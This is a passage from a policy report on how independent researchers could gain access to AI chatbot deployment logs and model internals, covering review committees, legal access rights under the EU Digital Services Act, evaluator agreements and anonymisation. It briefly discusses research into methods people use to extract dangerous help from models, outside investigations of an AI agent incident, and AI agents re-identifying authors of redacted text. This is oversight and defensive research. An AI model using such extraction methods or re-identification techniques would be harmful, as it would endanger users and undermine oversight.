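Ethics boards usually decide whether research on people is acceptable, leaving the access committee to decide who may use which data. The division is less clear at UK Biobank, where a research ethics committee has approved the whole resource as a "research tissue bank" and only projects that contact volunteers again need their own ethical approval. Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford, advises on applications, and the access committee can refer difficult ones to an ethics advisory committee. But no outside ethics board reviews most individual projects, so the access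 process has to catch any ethical problems. An AI scheme should also plan for projects that no outside ethics board reviews.

### Who should sit on the committee

Under UK Biobank's 2022 rules, a board member chairs the committee that reviews applications, and at least one other board member must sit on it. Outsiders may join but have no guaranteed seat. If the committee is not unanimous, the full board decides. Volunteers have a Participant Advisory Group, which comments on the applications the committee chooses to send it.

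Other schemes give the public a larger role. The independent review panel for SAIL, a databank, includes members of the public, medical associations and government departments, according to the Open Data Institute. Our Future Health, a British research programme, says in *Apply to access the data* that experts and public representatives sit on the board that reviews studies.

Reviewing applications requires experts who can tell when a sample is too small or when simple counts would answer the question. But these experts come from the same profession as the applicants and may share its eagerness for data. AI safety is also a small field, so reviewers will often know the applicants.

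Lay members are more likely to notice when a technically correct reading of the consent would surprise the people who gave it, which was the issue in UK Biobank's dispute over insurers. Participants' representatives can speak for groups that a randomly chosen lay member knows nothing about. For example, a Havasupai member of a review panel would probably have objected to the migration research straight away.

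These are arguments for giving all of them a vote, at least on sensitive studies. Chatbot users have no association that could nominate anyone, so a scheme could choose members at random from the users who have agreed to research. For a study of suicidal crises, it could add someone who has been through one. The company's staff should not vote, regardless of who appoints the members.

### How well committees perform

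UK Biobank supplied data for more than 4,000 projects between 2012 and mid-2024. A committee meeting four times a year would have had to review about 80 of them at each meeting, so staff approve the routine ones.

Even so, the process is slow. In April 2020 an application took about 19 weeks, and UK Biobank hoped to cut this to 12 by the end of that year, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020). UK Biobank's guidance gives an average of 15 weeks from submission to data, including the time to sign and pay.

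That is quick by the standards of the field. *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026), a proposal for sharing student data in two stages, cites two studies of access times. Macnair and colleagues (2021) found that access took 8 to 15 months across three UK health-data providers. Forster and colleagues (2025) estimated that a study across European countries could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. UK Biobank is helped by holding its own data under one consent form, one ethical approval and one fixed contract. An AI company could have the same arrangements. Without them, access might take so long that a researcher would receive logs of a model the company had already replaced.

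Refusal rates are harder to establish. UK Biobank publishes summaries of the projects it approves, but these don't show how many it turns down. A low refusal rate would not prove that review is lax, because staff send weak applications back for changes and researchers avoid requesting access they don't expect to get.

Committees can also interpret NIH's standard limits on data use differently, because the limits have no agreed hierarchy. For example, one committee might let a researcher test a new statistical method on data restricted to cancer research, while another might refuse because it doesn't consider statistics to be cancer research.

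The breach exposed a more basic limit of review before access. UK Biobank traced the three online listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the cases, according to the lead researchers, the person who exported the data was not registered on the project and had used a colleague's account. More careful vetting of the named applicants would not have caught either person. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight has to continue after the initial review for as long as researchers hold the data. Deletion at the end of a project also needs to be checked, since about 700 institutions with expired UK Biobank contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies.

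### Matching requests by software

Requests to dbGaP have grown exponentially since 2006, and committees cannot keep reading them all by hand. The Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to handle part of the work. Its designers wanted it to check only whether the intended use of the data matches the permitted use, according to Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS*.

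DUOS relies on the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for permissions such as "general research use" or "disease-specific research". The process works as follows:

1. The data holder translates the limits in the consent form into standard terms and attaches them to the dataset.
2. The applicant describes the proposed study in the same vocabulary.
3. The software checks whether the purpose falls within a permitted category and whether the applicant meets any extra conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.
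4. The committee receives the result alongside the application.

Because the terms are arranged in a hierarchy, a study can match a dataset even when their terms differ. A diabetes study, for example, can match a dataset that allows research on metabolic disease, because diabetes is a metabolic disease.

The Broad Institute tested the system on datasets from its own repository. It expressed 118 of 123 consent limits (96%) and all 52 research proposals in the standard terms, and the software agreed with the human committee in every case it decided. The result is impressive, but the test was small and limited to one institution. It shows that software can apply clearly written limits, but the software depends on an honest description of the study and cannot tell whether the applicant is competent or whether the sample is larger than the study needs.

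Matching the consent form can also be the wrong criterion for approving an application. The Havasupai form was so broad that a matching program would have approved the schizophrenia research.

The Broad Institute had to translate old consent forms into machine-readable terms. An AI scheme could avoid that work by writing its notice and its machine-readable terms together, with tags such as "mental health research allowed", "no quotation" or "no model training". Software could then reject requests that plainly conflict with the notice and approve simple requests for counts. People would still need to review any request that involved reading conversations.

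### Applying the criteria to AI safety

The biobank criteria need some changes before a committee can use them on deployment logs.

| Criterion | UK Biobank | A scheme for deployment logs |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Applicant confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest | Applicant names a possible harm and a decision that the answer could change |
| Fit with consent | Staff compare the project with the purpose that volunteers accepted | Reviewers check it against the areas and forbidden uses in the notice |
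| Need for the data | Applicant chooses a tier | Applicant justifies each type of record, the period and the number of conversations |
| Competence | Published papers and a post at a recognised institution | Relevant work of any kind, and an institution willing to sign the contract |
| Security | Contract, training and annual reports | The same, with a plan for handling dangerous findings |

Many safety researchers work independently or at small organisations and publish outside journals, so a competence test that counted only peer-reviewed papers would exclude some of the best of them. The scheme still needs an institution to hold responsible, so independent researchers could find a university or established non-profit to sign for them.

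Exploratory work also needs some allowance. Ito and colleagues point out that researchers often can't write a sensible analysis plan before they have seen the data. Safety researchers have this problem when they look for failures that nobody has described yet. A committee could approve a small sample for exploration and require a full plan before releasing more.

**Studies that may expose methods of misuse.** A researcher who wants to know how people obtain dangerous help from a model has to read some of the successful attempts. If all such studies were refused, only the company would know how well its safeguards work. The committee should ask what the study would reveal that an ordinary customer could not already discover, and whether defenders could act on it. It can approve the research while restricting what the researchers publish. They could publish rates and broad categories immediately,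 but send working prompts to the company first and allow a fixed period for repairs. If a method would help someone build a weapon, the details may have to stay unpublished permanently. At least one reviewer needs enough security knowledge to tell these cases apart.

The risk of embarrassing the company should never count against an application. UK Biobank's question about contentious output is useful for planning, but an AI scheme would need to define "contentious", or applications could be delayed to protect the company's reputation. The company should be able to correct factual errors and point out security risks, in writing and with a copy to the applicant. UK Biobank's two weeks' notice before publication is a reasonable precedent because it lets the organisation prepare without letting it interfere.

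Fifteen weeks is too long for a study of a model that a company plans to release next month. An unreleased model has few deployment logs, so most urgent requests would concern its internals, conversations with early testers or logs of its predecessor. Researchers could get authorisation in advance, as with NHGRI's library cards, and also agree standard methods with the committee ahead of time. The committee would then only have to decide whether a particular request fits.

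### Four review tracks

The tracks below are an untested proposal that combines UK Biobank's division between routine and contentious applications with pre-authorisation and automated matching. The deadlines are guesses at what a properly staffed committee could meet.

| Track | What it covers | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Group-level counts on topics that the notice allows, requested by authorised researchers | Software, with staff checking a sample | 2 working days |
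| Standard | Redacted conversations on ordinary topics, read in a controlled environment | Two experts and a lay member | 20 working days |
| Sensitive | Children, crises or deliberate misuse; gradients or fine-tuning | Full committee, including users' representatives and a security specialist | 40 working days |
| Urgent | A question that bears on a dated decision or a harm now under way | The chair, a security specialist and a lay member | 3 working days |

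Applicants would soon start calling routine requests urgent, so anyone using the urgent track should have to name the decision their findings could affect and the date it will be made. Access should expire after 30 days unless the full committee renews it, and the urgent panel should not be able to release model weights or children's conversations.

If the committee misses a deadline, the application should not be approved automatically, because the people who would bear the risk did not cause the delay. The committee could instead be required to publish the delay and its cause. This may be a mild sanction, but it would show whether delays fell mostly on studies the company disliked.

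### A specimen application

The following application is invented, as are the committee's replies. It uses the standard track.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Do assistants withdraw correct drug warnings when users object? |
| Applicants | A pharmacologist and two computer scientists at one university |
| Lay summary | People ask chatbots whether they can take two medicines together. We want to know how often the assistant gives a correct warning and then drops it because the user disagrees. |
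| Use of the answer | The company could correct the model, and pharmacists could warn patients |
| Data requested | 50,000 conversations from two versions of the model, with full account histories |
| Method | Software finds warnings followed by objections; the pharmacologist checks a sample |
| Planned outputs | Rates for each version and type of medicine; ten quoted exchanges |
| Conflicts of interest | One computer scientist advised a competing company until last year |
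| Contentious? | Possibly, since the results may reflect badly on the company |

The committee has no difficulty with the purpose, which falls under the notice's heading of health advice. It sends back these questions:

- *Why do you need account histories?* The warning and its withdrawal happen in the same conversation. The applicants agree to do without them.
- *Why 50,000 conversations?* If the assistant drops about 5% of its warnings, 5,000 relevant conversations from each version, with no more than one per user, would measure each rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The applicants accept 10,000 in total.
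- *Did the people you want to quote agree to it?* The applicants had not checked. They will quote only users who gave separate permission.
- *What will you do if a conversation suggests that someone is planning an overdose?* The applicants will alert the scheme's duty officer and make no attempt to identify the person themselves.

The committee approves the study for 12 months. The researchers must work inside the controlled environment and may not search for other topics without an amendment. The computer scientist who advised the competitor may write code but may not read conversations, which could reveal how the company's model handles medical questions. The company will see the paper two weeks before publication and may comment, but the researchers decide what to change. The scheme publishes the lay summary and these conditions on the day it grants access.

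### Signs of bad review

Vague criteria are the easiest fault to spot. If the rules let reviewers refuse a study because it is "not aligned with the programme's goals", applicants can't tell what would succeed, and reviewers can turn down almost anything. Publishing decisions, with confidential details removed, would fix this by giving later committees precedents to follow.

If a scheme has no deadlines, delays can end a study even when its application is never refused. Outsiders should be able to see how long applications take from submission to usable data, including the slowest ones, because a few could take a year without changing the average much. These times should include any period when staff are waiting for the company to supply information.

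A refusal that gives no reason, or only a vague one such as "the committee was not satisfied", leaves applicants guessing whether the problem was their security, their method or their likely findings. A useful refusal names the unmet criterion and the change that would meet it. UK Biobank's rules provide for this where a revised application might succeed.

In most cases, UK Biobank sends appeals back to the people who made the original decision, which is a serious weakness, although its committee can take outside advice. An AI scheme could instead send appeals to a small panel whose members had no part in the original decision, and give the panel the power to overturn it and a separate deadline for doing its review.

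## Who controls access, and on what terms researchers publish

An appeal panel's decision to overturn a refusal has no effect unless the data holder then releases the data. The company holds the deployment logs, and it has a stake in the findings. Even a fair committee is of little use if the company can ignore its decisions, withhold some of the records or cut findings before publication.

### Three possible gatekeepers

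A company can make access decisions itself or leave them to an independent intermediary. Or a regulator can make them and force the company to comply.

| | Company | Independent intermediary | Regulator with legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers? | Company staff | A committee that the company does not appoint | Officials, using criteria set by law |
| Who checks that the data are complete? | Nobody outside the company | The intermediary, if it can inspect the original records | The regulator can investigate, but is unlikely to check every dataset |
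| Who may redact? | The company, as far as its contract allows | The company proposes cuts and the intermediary decides | The company can ask for protection of its secrets, but does not approve the paper |
| What happens on refusal? | The researcher has no appeal | The researcher appeals within the scheme, but the company may leave it | The researcher can challenge an official refusal in court, and a company that disobeys risks a fine |

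Companies still control most access. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developers ran their own access programmes, which let them favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. None shared information about usage trends. Anthropic has review rights even in its 2026 usage-data pilot.

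Intermediaries differ in how much they control. UK Biobank holds the data, so it can check a researcher's file against the original. An intermediary that only selects researchers, which is the arrangement social media researchers tried first, has to trust the company for everything else.

### Social Science One and the missing half

In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. A few weeks later Facebook agreed to share data with researchers through a new scheme, Social Science One. Its founders, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, described the design in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2020). They thought no company would let outsiders both see everything and publish whatever they liked, so they gave the two rights to different groups. A commission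 of senior academics could learn confidential facts about Facebook's data, but its members gave up the right to publish research based on what they learned. Other researchers applied for particular datasets through peer review and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the research.

On paper, this arrangement dealt with selection, publication and money, but Facebook still had to produce the data. Its lawyers and engineers worried about privacy, the foundations threatened to withdraw, and researchers didn't get the main dataset until February 2020. It covered about 38 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook, with figures for how many users had seen and clicked on them.

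In September 2021, after researchers had been using the dataset for a year and a half, Facebook told them that its US figures left out about half of US users. The figures included only people who had engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to infer their leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures did not match Facebook's August report on popular content.

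Nobody has shown that Facebook did this on purpose, and the episode is more instructive if it was a mistake. Visibly political people probably share different news from everyone else, so the error could distort almost any finding about misinformation in the United States. Neither peer review nor the freedom to publish could reveal it. Giglietto found it by comparing totals from two sources. An intermediary with access to the original records could have made the same comparison before releasing the data.

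### The Meta election studies and "independence by permission"

For research on the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) worked closely with a small group of outside academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The academics took no money from the company, registered their plans before the analysis, and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, but its staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

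Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and the findings trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. In *Science*, he called it "independence by permission", which he did not consider independence at all. Meta had decided that the project would happen, and its staff knew what data existed, while the academics often did not know what to ask for.

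A later dispute supports his point about knowledge. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's normal, algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the normal feed around the election, which reduced the misinformation in it. The experiment could still be accurate for those months, but the feed it tested was not quite the usual one. AI researchers can easily run into the same problem. If a company changes a chatbot's instructions or safety filters partway through the study period, a researcher who doesn't know may attribute the result to the model.

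### Article 40: access as a legal right

The EU tried to let researchers study large platforms without needing the companies' permission. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, outside research on these platforms' risks used to depend on voluntary schemes, which limited what anyone could study. Article 40 of the DSA, the EU's main law on online services, obliges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with approved researchers. The research must concern either "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, minors or mental well-being, or the measures companies take against them.

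The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025. A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher works out what data to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues omit.
2. The researcher applies through an official portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. This can be the coordinator in the researcher's country or the one where the company has its EU base.
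3. The coordinator in the company's country decides, normally within 80 working days. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets out the data and the method of access. It can require researchers to work in a secure environment. It also publishes a summary.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
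6. Once the company provides access, it must tell the coordinator within three working days.

A company may also ask for mediation, but the coordinator doesn't have to take part and keeps the final decision. Commercial objections may justify a more secure method of access, but the Commission says they don't automatically justify refusal. Companies must supply codebooks and changelogs, which would help with the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found. The coordinator can end access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to the legal news site Mondaq's account of the Irish procedure.

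Applicants have to meet seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They also have to show that they can protect the data and that they need it for the period requested. The law restricts the data to research on systemic risks, as Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, states in its guidance, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Applicants must also commit to making their results publicly available free of charge.

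The regulation also means that a company doesn't need each user's consent to share data in response to a reasoned request. The company is legally required to share the data, and under the GDPR this obligation is a ground for processing personal data, even on sensitive subjects such as health. Researchers still need a legal basis of their own and have to show that they have assessed the risks to users.

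### What happened to the first applicants

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team was refused TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. On 19 February 2026 the Irish coordinator told the team that they had failed five of the seven conditions.

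One failure was purely administrative. All three applicants worked full time at Dutch universities, but they had sent proof of this in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use. The other failures concerned independence, security, their justification for the data and dates they requested, and how they would publish without exposing users. They had submitted the kind of data management plan that usually satisfies research funders. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that a university has to prepare with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff, and few researchers can get help from all of them. They also admit that they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance.

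*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and nobody had received data. Regulators had met the companies the day before to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At least one applicant, the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, has since gained access. It is using that access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch also campaigns on technology policy, so the rule on research organisations evidently doesn't exclude every group that does advocacy, which Harrington and Vermeulen had feared it might.

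The coordinator's 80 working days come to 16 weeks, and an objection from the company would add to that. UK Biobank took 15 weeks on average from application to data. Some of the early delay is due to the procedure being new, but one national authority also has to handle most of the requests, because most of the largest platforms in the EU are based in Ireland.

### Whether Article 40 covers chatbots

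On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its data-access duties have therefore not yet begun. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that a company that breaks the extra duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its global revenue.

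It is less clear which conversations the duties will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they treat the question as open.

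The difference is large for safety research. A study of which news sites ChatGPT cites would fit the search function, but a study of how it responds over several months to a suicidal teenager would probably need the chat function, even though the DSA explicitly covers risks to minors and mental well-being. Article 40 is an even worse fit for model internals. The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include recommendation data, experiments on new features and records of content moderation, but not weights or activations.

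### What two evaluators agreed to in 2026

Outsiders who want deeper access still negotiate with the companies. They are usually evaluators, meaning outside bodies that test a company's models or practices under an agreement or a legal power. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies what AI systems can do autonomously, took part in two of the most ambitious engagements of 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about the industry.

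The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, because METR had previously had to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

But a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew because it disliked the results. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective.

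METR openly acknowledges that depending on these companies affected what it published. It pushed back on relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but losing the comparisons is serious because customers and regulators have good reason to want them.

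The second engagement followed a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

| Term | What OpenAI and the investigators agreed |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits |
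| Scope | Seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
| Data | More than a thousand full transcripts, but no ability to query the main model |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Public notice | A statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free model use |

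OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back once to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they wrote in their draft that the data had gaps. Unlike the researchers who used Facebook's incomplete dataset, these investigators could question the people who had prepared the data, and found the gaps within weeks.

The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and any checking of its separate report, which the investigators did not see before publication. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not rerun what had happened under different conditions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query the model either, which may explain the restriction. Readers discussed this point under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*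 on the forum LessWrong.

OpenAI let the researchers print thirty verbatim excerpts of raw reasoning text. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases, so readers could see where the original wording was missing. This is a good compromise when the exact wording would reveal a genuine company secret and a paraphrase can still convey the meaning.

One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such an inquiry independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and refuse access next time. The investigators partly concede the point. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that OpenAI dictated them, so "independent" describes their analysis better than the terms they worked under.

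Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for an inquiry into its own incidents. The agreement, signed in September 2026, lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended only if both sides agree.

### Proposals for stronger rights

In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated programme for research on closed models. They addressed this to governments because they expected the most ambitious changes to need new policy. Since then, European lawmakers and AI companies have done more for evaluators than for researchers pursuing their own questions.

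The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest released versions, including their reasoning text where it exists, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are useful, but they don't give evaluators access to deployment logs. Developers also still choose the evaluators, and they don't have to provide access to a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

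The Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also allows it to appoint independent experts for an evaluation. A scientist could get access that way, but would be working on the Commission's question rather than their own.

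American law gives outsiders less access. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines these so narrowly that the OpenAI incident did not trigger a report. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

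In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. Short placements already happen by agreement. METR lists two three-week placements, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, both to test the companies' internal monitoring. A law could make placements permanent and stop a company from ending one that had become uncomfortable. It would matter a great deal whether the government or the company chose the evaluators.

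### Objections to outside control

**Capture.** Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to see its problems as the company does. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Refusing payment helps, and METR can afford to because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR's account shows that access can influence an evaluator as much as money can. A better remedy is to have someone other than the company appoint the evaluators, rotate them, and prevent the company from excluding one because of an earlier report. Social media experience also suggests keeping a separate route for outsiders, since Giglietto found the Facebook error using publicly available figures, without any special position inside the company.

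Companies have a genuine interest in protecting trade secrets, since even ordinary access through a programming interface can help someone copy a model. Article 40 sensibly calls for changing the method of access before refusing access altogether. In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, auditors could make up for shallower access to a model with more queries or computing power in some tasks but not others. A company that won't open part of its system could therefore offer these instead. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding counts of how often a chatbot gave dangerous advice, because those figures reveal little about how the model works.

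**Security.** Outside researchers can be targets for theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key in March and used about $600,000 worth of public models over three weeks. In May, other attackers probed its systems, and METR found that it had accidentally put some sensitive model outputs in a database that a skilled intruder could have reached, though it believes nobody took them. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It was already sorting company data into four levels of sensitivity and keeping the most sensitive behind internal barriers.

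These incidents are a good argument against sending copies of logs or weights to every research group, but they don't justify letting the company choose the researchers or edit their findings. An independent committee can approve the researchers, who can then work on the company's premises or in a controlled environment, as the OpenAI investigators did.

**Cost.** Six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, and Goanta and Iamnitchi found that even a failed application can occupy a university's legal and security staff. If researchers have to pay, only rich institutions will take part, but if the company pays them directly, it can reward the ones it likes. The DSA already charges the largest platforms an annual fee for their own supervision, and a similar levy on AI companies could go to an intermediary that distributes the money. Standard contracts and shared secure environments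 would also save each university from having to create its own.

The strongest of the three gatekeepers seems to be an intermediary that can inspect the original records and call on a regulator when a company refuses. It would have more expertise than a general regulator and wouldn't need the company's goodwill. No one has yet tried this with chatbot logs, and it would need a new law. Until one passes, researchers depend on contracts, so their wording matters a good deal.

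### What a sound agreement should contain

The researchers should write the questions, and the agreement should list the records, model versions and dates they need. It should also let the researchers follow evidence outside those dates if they explain why. The OpenAI investigators were limited to a fixed range of dates, while Anthropic's later agreement with METR allowed for material outside its range. The published paper should list anything the company kept out of scope.

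**Data completeness.** The company should describe how it selected the data, list everything it left out, and give the number of records before and after each exclusion. It should also supply a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its filters. A named executive should sign this description. Someone outside the company, preferably the intermediary, should compare the totals with other sources and draw a random sample from the original records. If an error turns up later, the company must tell every team that used the dataset.

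The researchers should decide what to publish, including results that embarrass the company. If the company does not respond within its two-week comment period, the researchers can publish. Any longer delay in publication to allow a dangerous flaw to be fixed needs a time limit set in advance. The company should promise not to withhold future access because of a paper's conclusions.

**Redaction.** The agreement should let the company cut only personal information, instructions that would help an attacker, and trade secrets it can identify specifically. "Non-public information" is far too broad a category, since almost every fact in a study of internal logs is non-public. Researchers should mark each cut in the text and paraphrase the removed material where they can. They should also write a public redaction statement, such as "The company removed four passages, two for privacy and two for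 security. One of the security cuts removed evidence for our third conclusion." Readers need to know about every cut, including those the researchers consider unimportant.

Researchers should take no fee from the company and hold no financial interest in it. They may accept free computing if the agreement fixes the amount in advance and the paper states its value. The company shouldn't be able to reduce that amount during the project. Money for long projects should come through a fund whose trustees the company does not appoint.

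Either the company or the researchers may need to end the access arrangement, for instance after a security breach. The intermediary should announce the withdrawal within a few days and include the reason each side gives. Researchers should keep the right to publish what they had already found, subject to the same limits on redaction. Otherwise, a company could wait for early results and withdraw to prevent the publication of bad ones.

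**Dispute resolution.** The company and the researchers should name an arbitrator before the work begins. The arbitrator should have access to the unredacted text and enough technical knowledge to judge a claim of secrecy. Ten working days would be a reasonable deadline for settling a dispute over a passage. The company should have to justify any cut it wants, and the researchers should be free to publish the rest of the paper while they wait. If the company refuses to hand over agreed data, the arbitrator should be able to order it to do so and publish the order.

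## Removing identities from conversations and testing the result

Even a good agreement with researchers lets the company remove personal information from what it shares, so someone has to decide what counts as personal information in a conversation. Usually that means names and numbers, but removing those no longer protects people well. In 2026, several research teams showed that an AI agent with a search engine can often identify the speaker in a text after software has removed the names.

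### What "anonymous" means in law

People use three words almost interchangeably for data without names:

- **Pseudonymised** data has codes in place of names, and someone still holds the information needed to reverse the codes.
- **De-identified** data has lost a set of identifying details, such as names and phone numbers. The word describes what someone did to the data and leaves open whether it worked.
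- **Anonymous** data relates to nobody whom its holder could realistically identify.

The GDPR covers personal data, including pseudonymised data held by anyone who can reverse the codes and de-identified data from which people can still be identified. It does not cover anonymous data, so a company can share such data without a legal basis, and users can't demand it back. Wrongly calling data anonymous therefore strips users of several protections.

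In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge hypothetical cases of data sharing. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal information made sharing more acceptable to them, while the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect.

The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital can identify the patients, so the records remain personal data there, but they may be anonymous at the institute. Similarly, if an AI company shares coded excerpts from its logs and keeps the originals, the excerpts remain personal data for the company.

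The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still in draft, set three tests. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

1. **No record isolation.** The data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person. A record means everything in the data known to relate to the same person.
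2. **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
3. **No inference.** Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual from the data. The conclusion has to be one that could affect the person and that depends on their own data. Learning from a dataset that nurses often sleep badly, and guessing that a particular nurse does too, doesn't count.

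Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis, because it may still be impossible to identify a person from a unique record. Almost any chat longer than a few lines will fail the first test and need this analysis. The chance of identification must be insignificant for everyone in the dataset, though it need not be zero. If the chance is higher for anyone, the company must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the risky records separately.

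The EDPB also says that a contract forbidding re-identification is not equivalent to a law forbidding it. It adds that a company should not assume nobody will be motivated to try, or call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes a more concrete test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*. The test is whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, could do so. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner, and can search the internet and public records, use AI chatbots, and question people who might know more. A lucky guess doesn't count as identification, since the intruder needs some certainty that the data is about one person and not another. The guidance is under review after a change in British law, but the test is easy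 to apply to chats.

### Cleaning one conversation

Suppose a user sends a chatbot this invented message:

> I'm Ruth Penhallow, the only vet on Carrow Island. I haven't slept properly since the ferry accident on 14 March. My brother-in-law Tom was the skipper and the inquiry opens on Monday. Dr Shah put me on sertraline, but I've also been taking ketamine from the surgery. Could I lose my licence? My number is 07700 900143.

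A thorough pipeline would put it through six steps.

| Step | What happens to the chat | What still points to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Remove account data | Her email address, payment details, device and location go; a random code replaces her account number | The whole message |
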